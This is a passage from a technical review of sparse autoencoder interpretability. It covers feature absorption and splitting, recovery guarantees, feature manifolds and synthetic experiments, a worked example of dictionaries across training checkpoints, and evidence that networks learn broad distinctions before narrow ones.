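Here $k$ counts active children, unlike the $k$ in TopK, and the penalty charges $\lambda$ for each active latent regardless of its size. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent along $v$ pays only $\lambda$ for sparsity, but it misses $k$ perpendicular components of length $\alpha$, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is at least as cheap when

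$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.50 for two active children, about 0.31 for five, and approaches 0.25 as their number grows. With one active child, the shared latent is never the better choice, because the child's own latent represents it alone and without error. This limits how often the result applies to single tokens, since a token such as "apple" may activate only one kind of fruit.

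Zhang and colleagues call this outcome "absorption", but in a different sense from the one Chanin and colleagues introduced. Zhang and colleagues mean that the children collapse into a shared parent direction and the information specific to each child is lost. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the child latent remains and takes on the parent's direction, and the parent latent stops firing on the child's inputs. The formula therefore does not predict when a punctuation latent will stop firing on commas.

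It also compares only the two pure strategies. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic families for 16 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. In 12 of them, the SAEs switched strategies close to the predicted point. The other four all had 16 children per family, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues first tested a preregistered measure on public SAEs for Pythia-160M. Its correlation with the predicted boundary was +0.41, whereas the theory required −0.6 or lower, and they traced much of this to differences in family size. They then developed a measure of how much closer the dictionary's directions lie to the parent than to its children. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. These results agree with the theory's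 ordering, but they test the formula only loosely because the calculation used the size of each family instead of the number of children active on an input.

### What an optimal dictionary can keep

The two-latent proof doesn't show whether another dictionary could keep the parent and child features separate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) answers this for an idealized L1 dictionary by deriving a condition that any optimal set of latents must satisfy. A dictionary is not optimal if a small change to its latents' activations would lower the loss.

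For two latents the condition is fairly simple. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, $z$ the activation of the second latent, and $m$ its average activation. Consider only the inputs on which the first latent is off. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z - m}{m}$$

on those inputs. Suppose the second latent is independent of the first and fires with strength 1 on 5% of inputs. The ratio then runs from −1 to 19, so every angle satisfies the condition. For a parent and child the result is very different. Whenever the parent latent is off, the child latent is off too, so the ratio is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two latents point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore cannot have a parent latent and a child latent that fire together as the features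 do.

Splitting and absorption both remove this instability. Splitting replaces the parent latent with one latent per child, and these rarely fire together. In absorption, the parent latent remains but fires only on inputs without any of the absorbed children. Dorrell describes this as splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". A related condition leads to a form of hedging when a concept has no latent of its own. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model.

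Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for a middle layer of GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on English web text similar to the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that usually fires on French loan words in English text fires so widely on French text that it becomes the parent of a grammatical latent. Whether two latents form a hierarchy thus depends on the text as well as the model, and a dictionary retrained on French might rearrange them.

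If two latents are active on some input, the triangle argument shows that a third latent pointing straight at that input can give the same reconstruction with less total activation. Given enough latents, this ideal dictionary can therefore lower its loss by giving each ray of data its own latent, where a ray is a direction from the dictionary's bias in which inputs lie. Inputs on the same ray can share a latent, and inputs very close to the bias need none. As the dictionary grows, splitting therefore continues even when there are far more latents than the model has features, because each common combination of features can get its own latent.

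This limit applies to dictionaries that can choose the best activations for each input, but a real SAE has to compute them with an encoder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single ReLU latent can fire on exactly a given set of inputs only if a flat boundary separates that set from all other inputs. This often makes it difficult to separate a child feature's inputs from the rest of its parent's. Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal.

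### A fixed set of features

Peng and colleagues base their prediction that parents return in wide dictionaries on a postulate about the model. The model has $M$ features with fixed directions $a_1, \ldots, a_M$, and every activation vector is an exact sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

in which at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. The directions must also keep different sparse combinations distinguishable. Under these assumptions, and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, Peng and colleagues prove that merging has a price. Any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs everything exactly must use at least $2K$ latents on some inputs.

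Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to reconstruct everything. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and rank the features from most to least common. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, let $T(n)$ be the sum of these shares over all features ranked below $n$. If the dictionary may use $K$ latents per input and its error is close to the best possible for its size, it recovers every feature for which

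$$p_i \ge C\,T(n),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $M$. A feature is safe if it is common enough relative to everything the dictionary has no room for. As $n$ grows, $T(n)$ shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features, while the common ones remain.

A dictionary with low error must reconstruct common combinations of features well, so it needs latents that span nearly the same space as the features in each combination. The proof then compares overlapping combinations to isolate the individual features.

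The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(n)$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, and the guarantee covers on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ features. With 10,000 latents, that is about 100 features, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and think a stronger theorem should be possible.

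The basic theorem excludes hierarchies because it requires every feature to appear sometimes without each of the others. An extension covers families with one parent and two children, only one of which is active at a time. It gives a similar guarantee, with $n$ divided by three because each family needs three latents.

Peng and colleagues use such a family to explain why a parent might disappear and return. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the dictionary learns mostly the pet direction with a little of dog and cat, and the latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is one for pet plus dog and another for pet plus cat, so no latent fires on pets in general. With three latents, pet, dog and cat each get their own. The "a" latent in their Gemini dictionaries follows the same pattern.

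This result is compatible with the absorption proof, in which a dictionary with enough latents for both features still absorbs the parent, because the theories differ in two assumptions. Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active latents and do not penalize their use, so absorption helps only when the dictionary needs the spare latent elsewhere. They also let a child's strength exceed its parent's by any ratio, so absorption requires a negative activation on some inputs, whatever the value of $\delta$. Some of the parent's direction can still be subtracted from the child's, but each latent then fires on the same inputs as its feature. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees the firing patterns but not the directions.

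The two accounts therefore imply that parents should remain vulnerable to absorption at any width with an L1 penalty, but should return with TopK if $k$ is large enough. The dictionaries in which the "a" latent returned all used TopK, so they do not test the prediction for L1. TopK alone does not prevent absorption, since Chanin and colleagues also found it in a batch version of TopK trained on 12 synthetic features.

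### Features that lie on a surface

In the theories so far, a feature is a single direction. Some properties may instead occupy a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space. Shi and colleagues mention a language model that represents a count of characters along a curve. Neighboring counts have similar vectors, so there is no obvious place to divide the curve.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Each latent covered an arc of the circle. Adding latents shortened the arcs and kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens of latents. Going from 8 latents to 24 looks like feature splitting, but the narrower latents do not correspond to more specific features that the small dictionary had missed. There is no right number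 of latents for the circle, whereas in the theory of Peng and colleagues the right number is $M$.

Common manifolds could also take latents away from rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this by asking how a dictionary should divide its $n$ latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$. The dictionary minimizes

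$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = n.$$

If every feature is a single direction, one latent each is enough, and a larger dictionary covers more features in order of frequency. Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n_i^{-b}$, and that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+a)}$. At the optimum, moving one latent between features should bring no gain, which gives

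$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+b)} \propto i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}.$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $n$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of all latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features covered grows only as $n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. In a simulation with $a = 0.5$, a single common manifold with a small $b$ took most of the latents, and a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

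It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues estimate that $a$ might be around 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs, but this estimate assumes one latent per feature. For points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $b$ was only about 0.05, which is in the bad range. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Features in language models vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues regard this result as the strongest argument against their concern.

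This result seems to conflict with the ideal dictionary, which would still benefit from a latent for every ray. The encoder likely explains the difference. On a hollow circle, a flat boundary can cut off a short arc, so a latent can fire on that arc alone. When points also vary in distance from the center, the same boundary cuts off a wide range of angles among distant points and none among near ones. A trained SAE may therefore learn just a few latents that span the space.

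Latents that tile a manifold closely should also have neighbors with almost the same decoder direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. In the SAE they studied more closely, the nearest neighbor in every such pair was dead. An image model had many more close pairs, although some could be duplicates of one feature. Extensive tiling remains possible in language models, but there is little direct evidence for it.

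### Tests on synthetic data

Researchers can test these theories on artificial activations built from known features. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an L1 SAE with four latents. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could appear only alongside the first, the SAE absorbed the first into the second and still recovered the other two.

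Absorption was only partial when the parent varied in strength. With both features at strength 1, the child latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22. The two-latent calculation gives these values for $\delta \approx 0.78$ if decoder directions have length one. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, just below this $\delta$, the parent latent switched off.

The SAE also absorbed part of the parent feature when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone. Any absorption in this case prevents perfect reconstruction, because the child latent adds some of the parent's direction even when the parent is absent. Absorption still occurred because it reduced the L1 penalty by more than it increased the reconstruction error. In L1 dictionaries, imperfect nesting therefore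 weakens absorption but does not remove it.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much larger test with a different outcome. The test followed a protocol from a research agenda on superposition. The agenda includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined, which is full absorption. The protocol was designed to test when trained SAEs recover the features and when they merge them in this way.

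The artificial data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. The fraction of nested pairs, the L1 penalty and the SAE width varied between runs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 with different random seeds for each of ten combinations of settings. A dictionary counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. A merge was a latent that closely matched a combination of two features but neither feature alone.

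None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Five contained a "split", all among the 20 SAEs with 512 latents instead of 256. In this protocol, a split means two latents match the same feature, so these were duplicates rather than a parent replaced by its children.

The SAEs had instead settled into what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. An input with four to eight active features typically activated 75 to 125 latents. Doubling the training length for the best-aligned setting at the smaller width raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs with a faster, more common method, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol. These also contained no full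 recoveries or merges.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Four-feature test | 256-feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 4 in 50 | 256 in 64 |
| Directions | Perpendicular | Random, so they overlap |
| Features active on an average input | 0.4 | 4 to 8 |
| Strength of an active feature | 1 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Inputs with a given nested child | 5% | About 0.1% |
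| Latents | 4 | 128, 256 or 512 |

Absorption lowers the loss in proportion to the share of inputs that contain the child, so for the same penalty the reduction is about 50 times smaller in the larger test. Nested children in that test are also rarer than other features, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity, as Plascencia notes.

The rarity of child features cannot be the whole explanation, though. The SAEs failed to recover the features even when no pairs were nested, perhaps because so many overlapping features were active at once. Absorption requires latents that roughly match features, so the missing merges are weak evidence against the absorption theory. The data and the SAE also differ from the two-feature proof in several ways, and Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample or the course of training is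 responsible.

Other synthetic tests show partial recovery. In one that Shi and colleagues describe, SAEs best recovered the features that fired most often, in line with the recovery principle. They also describe an experiment in which 22 features each had a latent with a similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

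The diffuse phase may be a bigger problem than absorption when comparing checkpoints. Within each setting, Plascencia's 20 seeds reached final losses that agreed to three decimal places, but the latents remained far from most of the true features. So dictionaries trained on two checkpoints can have equally low and stable losses even if neither shows which features the model has.

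## A worked example: a fixed-size dictionary on a model that changes

This calculation uses made-up round numbers, not published results, to show how a fixed-size dictionary might respond as a model changes between checkpoints. It covers one family of features and shows when several narrow latents replace a single broad one.

### One family, one active latent

Suppose that a model represents commas with a direction $p$, and that commas have $k$ different uses, such as separating the items of a list or closing a clause. (Here $k$ counts the uses, not the active latents of a TopK dictionary.) Commas appear on a share $q$ of inputs. Every comma has exactly one use, and all the uses are equally common. A comma with use $i$ then adds

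$$p + \alpha c_i$$

to the activation vector. The directions $p, c_1, \ldots, c_k$ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and $\alpha$ is the strength with which the model marks the use. At $\alpha = 0$, the model represents all commas alike. Refinement in training means that $\alpha$ grows.

The dictionary can activate only one latent for this family on any input, because the other active latents are needed for other features. The total number of latents assigned to the family, $g$, can still vary. If $g$ is smaller than $k$, some uses have to share a latent.

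Take a latent shared by $m$ uses. Its best reconstruction is the average of their activation vectors, which gets $p$ exactly right but blurs the uses together. For each use, the squared error is

$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

which adds up to $\alpha^2(m-1)$ over the $m$ uses. Adding this up over all $g$ latents gives $\alpha^2(k-g)$, however the uses are grouped. Each use appears on a share $q/k$ of inputs, so the average error is

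$$\frac{q\alpha^2(k-g)}{k}.$$

Each extra latent therefore reduces the reconstruction error by $q\alpha^2/k$, until every use has its own latent. The first latent reduces the error by much more, because without it the dictionary would miss $p$ as well.

### The value of a latent elsewhere

A dictionary of fixed size has to take these extra latents from somewhere else. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, described an early version of this trade-off, in which a latent that represents a common combination of two features is unavailable for a rarer third feature. Let $v$ be the error that a latent would save in its best use outside the family. The family splits when $q\alpha^2/k$ exceeds $v$, or equivalently when

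$$\alpha^2 > \frac{kv}{q}.$$

In the simplest model Michaud and colleagues consider, every feature has strength one and latents go to the most common features first. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, $v$ is the frequency of the most common feature that still has no latent. A wider dictionary covers rarer features, so its $v$ is lower.

Suppose commas appear on 1% of inputs and have four uses, so $q = 0.01$ and $k = 4$. We compare a wide dictionary with $v = 0.0001$ and a narrow one with $v = 0.001$.

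| $\alpha$ | Saving per extra latent | Latents in the wide dictionary | Latents in the narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000025 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.000225 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.000625 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.0016 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0025 | 4 | 4 |

The wide dictionary splits the family at $\alpha = 0.2$ and the narrow one at about 0.63. Each use appears on one input in 400, more often than the features competing for latents in either dictionary. The uses get their own latents late only because the model marks them weakly at first.

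These two dictionaries need not differ enormously in size. Gao and colleagues' fitted formula implies that, for GPT-4 dictionaries with 32 active latents, the reducible error falls with width as about $n^{-0.16}$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exponent for transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict the output of a model component instead of rebuilding its input. If the error falls at this rate, the reduction in error from one more latent falls as $n^{-1.16}$, and a tenfold drop in $v$ requires about seven times as many latents. Doubling the width lowers the threshold for $\alpha$ by about a third.

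### Gradual growth

Suppose $\alpha$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over training while $v$ stays constant. A researcher using the wide dictionary would find one comma latent until 20% through training and four afterwards. A researcher using the narrow dictionary would find the same change at 63%. Both would be describing the same model, and nothing special happens in it at either point.

Although $\alpha$ grows smoothly, the split also looks sudden in both dictionaries because all three extra latents save the same amount and so become worthwhile at the same moment. Before that, the growth shows up only in the reconstruction error. In the narrow dictionary, the family's error rises to 0.003 just before the split and then drops to zero.

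The gap between the two dates is the time $\alpha$ takes to grow from 0.2 to 0.63. If $\alpha$ grew from 0 to 1 between 45% and 55% of training, the dates would be 47% and about 51%. With widely spaced checkpoints, the researchers might not notice the gap.

### Sudden learning

Now suppose that $\alpha$ is 0 for the first half of training and then jumps to 0.8. The jump crosses both thresholds at once, so both dictionaries show the split at 50% of training, when the model itself changed.

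Whether the widths agree depends on the size of the jump as well as its speed. If $\alpha$ had jumped only to 0.5, the wide dictionary would still have split at 50%, but the narrow one would never have split. A researcher with only the narrow dictionary might conclude that the model never learned to distinguish the uses of a comma.

### No change in the family

In the third case, $\alpha$ stays at 0.3 throughout training, so the way the model represents commas and their uses does not change. The dictionary's width and settings also stay the same. Only $v$ changes, falling from 0.001 to 0.0001. An extra latent for the family always saves 0.000225, which is too little at the start of training but enough by the end. If $v$ falls linearly, four latents replace the single comma latent 86% of the way through training.

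Several things could lower $v$. The model might come to represent some unrelated material more weakly, so that the latents describing it reduce the error less. The dictionary might also have more live latents at one checkpoint than at another. Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders of equal nominal width with different activation functions, and found 41% of latents dead with one and about 3% with another. With the same scaling exponent, a change of that size between checkpoints would lower $v$ by about 44%, even if the model had not changed.

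A tenfold fall is probably extreme, but a much smaller one is enough to split a family already near its threshold. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the family splits if $v$ falls from 0.00025 to 0.0002. A model has so many families that some are likely to be this close to their thresholds.

Reversing the third case gives an apparent merge. If $v$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, four comma latents become one, and the model seems to have lost a distinction that it still represents just as strongly. This direction may be more common. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. If longer training also makes a model harder to describe, $v$ would tend to rise during pretraining.

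A rise in $v$ can even hide refinement in the model. Suppose that $\alpha$ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while $v$ rises from 0.0002 to 0.001. The saving from an extra latent grows from 0.000225 to 0.0009, so it starts above $v$ and ends below it. The dictionary goes from four latents to one, even though the model represents the distinction twice as strongly.

### The missing parent latent

After the split, the four latents point along $p + \alpha c_1$ to $p + \alpha c_4$, and none of them fires on all commas. The model still adds $p$ to every comma's activation vector, so anyone who knew the direction $p$ could read the same value of 1 from each vector. The dictionary also retains this information in a less convenient form, since each comma activates exactly one of the four latents.

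A dictionary with separate latents for $p$ and for each $c_i$ would mirror the model more closely. But it would need five latents instead of four and would have to activate two of them on every comma, without reducing the error further. For a similar reason, Dorrell argues that feature splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

Whether this looks like a split depends on how a researcher matches latents across checkpoints. At $\alpha = 0.3$, each of the four new latents has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the old comma latent. If the method allows several latents to match the same one, all four match the old latent, which clearly appears to have split. If the method pairs latents one to one, only one of the four can match it, and the other three look new. A method that compares the inputs on which latents fire might not match any of them, because each new latent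 fires on only a quarter of the old one's inputs.

### What belongs to the model and what to the dictionary

In the gradual case, the researcher would be right that the model learned to distinguish the uses of a comma during training, but wrong to treat the date of the split as the date of learning, or an abrupt split as a sign that the model learned abruptly. The date and abruptness of the split both depend on $v$, which depends partly on the width. The researcher chooses the width, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey, whereas the number of features in the model is unknown.

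One dictionary's latent counts cannot distinguish the three cases, because the count rises from one to four in each. Dictionaries of several widths at the same checkpoints could help, because the date of this increase should differ between widths only with gradual growth or changes in $v$. Measuring $\alpha$ directly would be better still, because different dates would not show which of these two occurred.

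### Simplifications

The split is abrupt partly because all the uses are equally common. If they made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of commas, the narrow dictionary would split the family in three steps, at $\alpha \approx 0.55$, 0.66 and 0.88. The most common use would get its own latent first. With gradual growth, the split would be spread over a third of training, though each step would still be sudden.

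The calculation also assumes that $v$ is independent of the family. This is reasonable for one family in a large dictionary, but many families may change at once and compete for the same latents. If every distinction in the model grew stronger in proportion, $v$ would rise along with $\alpha^2$, and there would be no reason to reallocate latents.

This example allows only one active latent, so it leaves out other effects of sparsity. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues derived never favors a shared latent when only one child is active, so the shortage of latents causes all the sharing here. An L1 penalty would delay the split a little, because a latent for a single use has to be slightly more active than a shared one. The calculation also leaves out absorption, which Chanin and colleagues proved can occur without changing reconstruction error.

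Treating the directions as perpendicular is an approximation, though some evidence supports it. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured the average representations of concepts such as "mammal" and "dog" in 44 vision and language models. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent, as in the example. The cosine similarity between parent and child averaged about 0.72, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1 if the measured parent is $p$ itself, or about 1.3 if it is the average of four children. Either value is above both thresholds, so for families like these both dictionaries would show the split, but at different points in training. But the measurements come from finished models and average over many inputs, so they don't show how $\alpha$ grows. *Hierarchical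 Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also finds hierarchical geometry in language models, but argues that it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

Other active features would make weak distinctions harder to use. If the encoder and decoder directions are the same, then at $\alpha = 0.2$ the right latent responds to a comma only about 0.04 more strongly than the wrong ones. With 30 other features active at strength one, in random directions of a 768-dimensional space, interference would typically shift that difference by about 0.05. A wrong latent would often respond more strongly than the right one, which would reduce the benefit of splitting. The wide dictionary would therefore probably split the family later than 20% of the way through training, and the gap between the two dates would be smaller.

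The most doubtful assumption is that SAE training finds the best allocation at every checkpoint. In Plascencia's synthetic tests, most latents stayed far from the true features. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents, with everything else the same, raised the share of features that had their own closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. No change in the sparsity penalty or the number of nested features raised that share as much. Width also mattered in those tests, but not through the orderly trade-off assumed here, so the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.63 are not predictions for a real SAE.

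## Evidence without dictionaries that models learn coarse distinctions first

The worked example assumed that a model marks the uses of a comma more strongly as training goes on. Researchers can check whether models refine their representations in this way without fitting a dictionary. They can solve the learning equations of a simple network, compare a network's errors on broad and narrow categories, or measure what saved checkpoints represent.

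### A network that learns in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a linear network with two layers of weights. The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network has to predict the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The network computes a hidden vector $h = W^1x$ and then the prediction $\hat{y} = W^2h$. The extra layer changes how the network learns, because the update to each layer depends on the weights of the other, even though a single matrix could compute the same function.

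If the network learns slowly and the inputs are uncorrelated, its progress depends only on a matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ that records how strongly each property goes with each item. The singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T}.$$

Each $v^\alpha$ places the items along one distinction, $u^\alpha$ gives the properties that go with it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures its strength.

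A slight extension of an example that Saxe and colleagues use has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Adding up the statistics over the four items gives the following modes.

| Distinction | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
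| None (common to all) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the bird–fish one because it involves all four items and more of their properties.

Let $a(t)$ be the strength with which the network has learned a mode by time $t$. If the initial weights are small, every mode grows independently according to

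$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The solution, starting from $a_0$, is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

A mode that starts near zero grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at $s$. This takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong modes first.

### Two modes in numbers

Suppose that both the animal–plant and bird–fish modes start at 0.001. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned. It also shows the canary's hidden vector, whose component along each mode is $\sqrt{a(t)}$ times the canary's entry in the table above. (The network may rotate all its hidden vectors together, which changes none of these lengths.)

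| Time | Animal–plant mode learned | Bird–fish mode learned | Canary's animal component | Canary's bird component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 2% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| $2\tau$ | 37% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| $3\tau$ | 95% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

At $3\tau$ the network has almost finished learning to tell animals from plants, but it has learned less than a third of the difference between birds and fish. At $2.5\tau$, its output for whether a salmon can fly is about 0.38, where 0 means no and 1 means yes, because it treats the salmon partly as a generic animal and some animals fly. The output later falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

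A network with one layer of weights does not learn in such stages. Each mode's remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction per unit of time, whatever its singular value, so both modes would be 63% complete at $1\tau$. Learning broad distinctions first therefore requires depth as well as hierarchical data.

Between $3\tau$ and $5\tau$, the canary's bird component nearly doubles while its animal component hardly changes. The salmon keeps the same animal component and gains an equal component in the opposite direction along the bird–fish axis. Refinement here adds a new direction for the finer distinction and leaves the coarse one in place, just as $p$ stayed fixed while $\alpha$ grew in the worked example.

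The order of learning also depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues construct hierarchies in which the middle categories have opposing properties, as if birds and fish differed far more than animals usually do. The middle level then has the largest singular value, and the network learns it before the broad level. They also show that a category can be too small or too noisy for the network to learn at all.

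### From items to next words

For a language model, contexts take the place of items, and the words that can follow them take the place of properties. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) build a table of which words follow which contexts in the training data, center it, and analyze its singular modes. They compare these with the modes of the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-word probabilities. The singular values of the logit matrix start small, and the ones that end up largest begin to grow first.

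With a squared-error loss, the problem is equivalent to the one that Saxe and colleagues solved, and each mode appears at a time proportional to the inverse of its singular value. Language models use cross-entropy loss, under which the modes interact, and for that case Zhao and Thrampoulidis have experiments but no proof. They also let each context have any vector, instead of one that a transformer computes, and assume that these vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Real models usually have far fewer.

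Their clearest experiment did use a transformer, which had two layers and was trained on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20, it had learned which attributes call for an animal and which for a plant. It learned narrower attributes, such as living in water or reproducing with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. The experiment directly compares coarse and fine levels of one hierarchy, but in a tiny artificial language.

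Frequency can produce a similar order even without a hierarchy. In another test, Zhao and Thrampoulidis gave a model two common classes and two rare ones. It separated the common classes by step 13 and began to recognize the rare ones only around step 30. A broad category usually covers more text than a narrow one, so a model may learn it earlier because it sees more examples. The two explanations are compatible in the theory, where breadth and frequency both raise the singular value. A broad-first order is therefore not evidence that models are specially biased toward abstract concepts.

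### Image classifiers

Accuracy tests also favor broad categories, because choosing among three groups is easier than choosing among a thousand classes. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) controlled for this in *Hypernym Bias* using ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. They trained networks on only the 1,000 classes, then checked whether each predicted class fell in the right broad group: animals, artifacts or everything else. For comparison, they assigned the classes at random to three groups of the same sizes.

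A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs on the real groups and after 64 on the random groups. Adjusted for lucky guesses, accuracy on the random groups improved at the same pace as accuracy on the individual classes. Three other architectures also learned the real groups faster. Since the random groups were equally easy to guess, the early success on the real groups must come from what their members have in common.

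Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes inside the network with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. In the top layers, the correlation rose rapidly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 midway through training and then declined, which suggests that later training can weaken structure learned earlier. They connect the decline to neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach when they fit their training data perfectly. In that state, the class averages are equally far apart, so one breed of cat is as far from another as it is from a truck.

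The ResNet-50's best accuracy at sorting images into the three groups was still 97.7%, so the coarse distinction remained recoverable. But the direction that animals share may have shrunk relative to the directions that distinguish them. A language model can't reach full neural collapse in the same way, because many contexts have several correct next words. Its coarse directions could still weaken late in training, and a dictionary's broad latent might then disappear partly because the model changed.

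### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

A hierarchical arrangement of concepts inside a model could also have a simpler source than learned categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, the vectors depend on the matrix

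$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is positive when two words co-occur more often than chance. Each axis of the vectors is an eigenvector of $M$, and its eigenvalue determines how far the words spread along it.

Words that are close in WordNet tend to co-occur more. For a hierarchy of organisms, the paper fits $M$ as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree. Consider a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The fitted formula gives an eigenvalue of about 2.7 for the axis separating plants from animals, and about 1.8 for each of the axes separating flowers from trees and birds from fish. The paper proves that the main broad split is at least as strong as the narrower ones in any full binary tree where $M$ depends only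 on distance.

The output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B show much the same pattern. In both the model and vectors built from the fitted formula, the difference between a child and its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent. Pairwise word statistics alone can produce this geometry, which the worked example assumed, so finding it in a checkpoint is weak evidence that the model uses a hierarchy in its computation. The theory also describes vectors after training. If a network learns stronger modes first, we'd expect the plant–animal split to appear before the others, but the paper doesn't test this.

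### Verb classes in GPT-2

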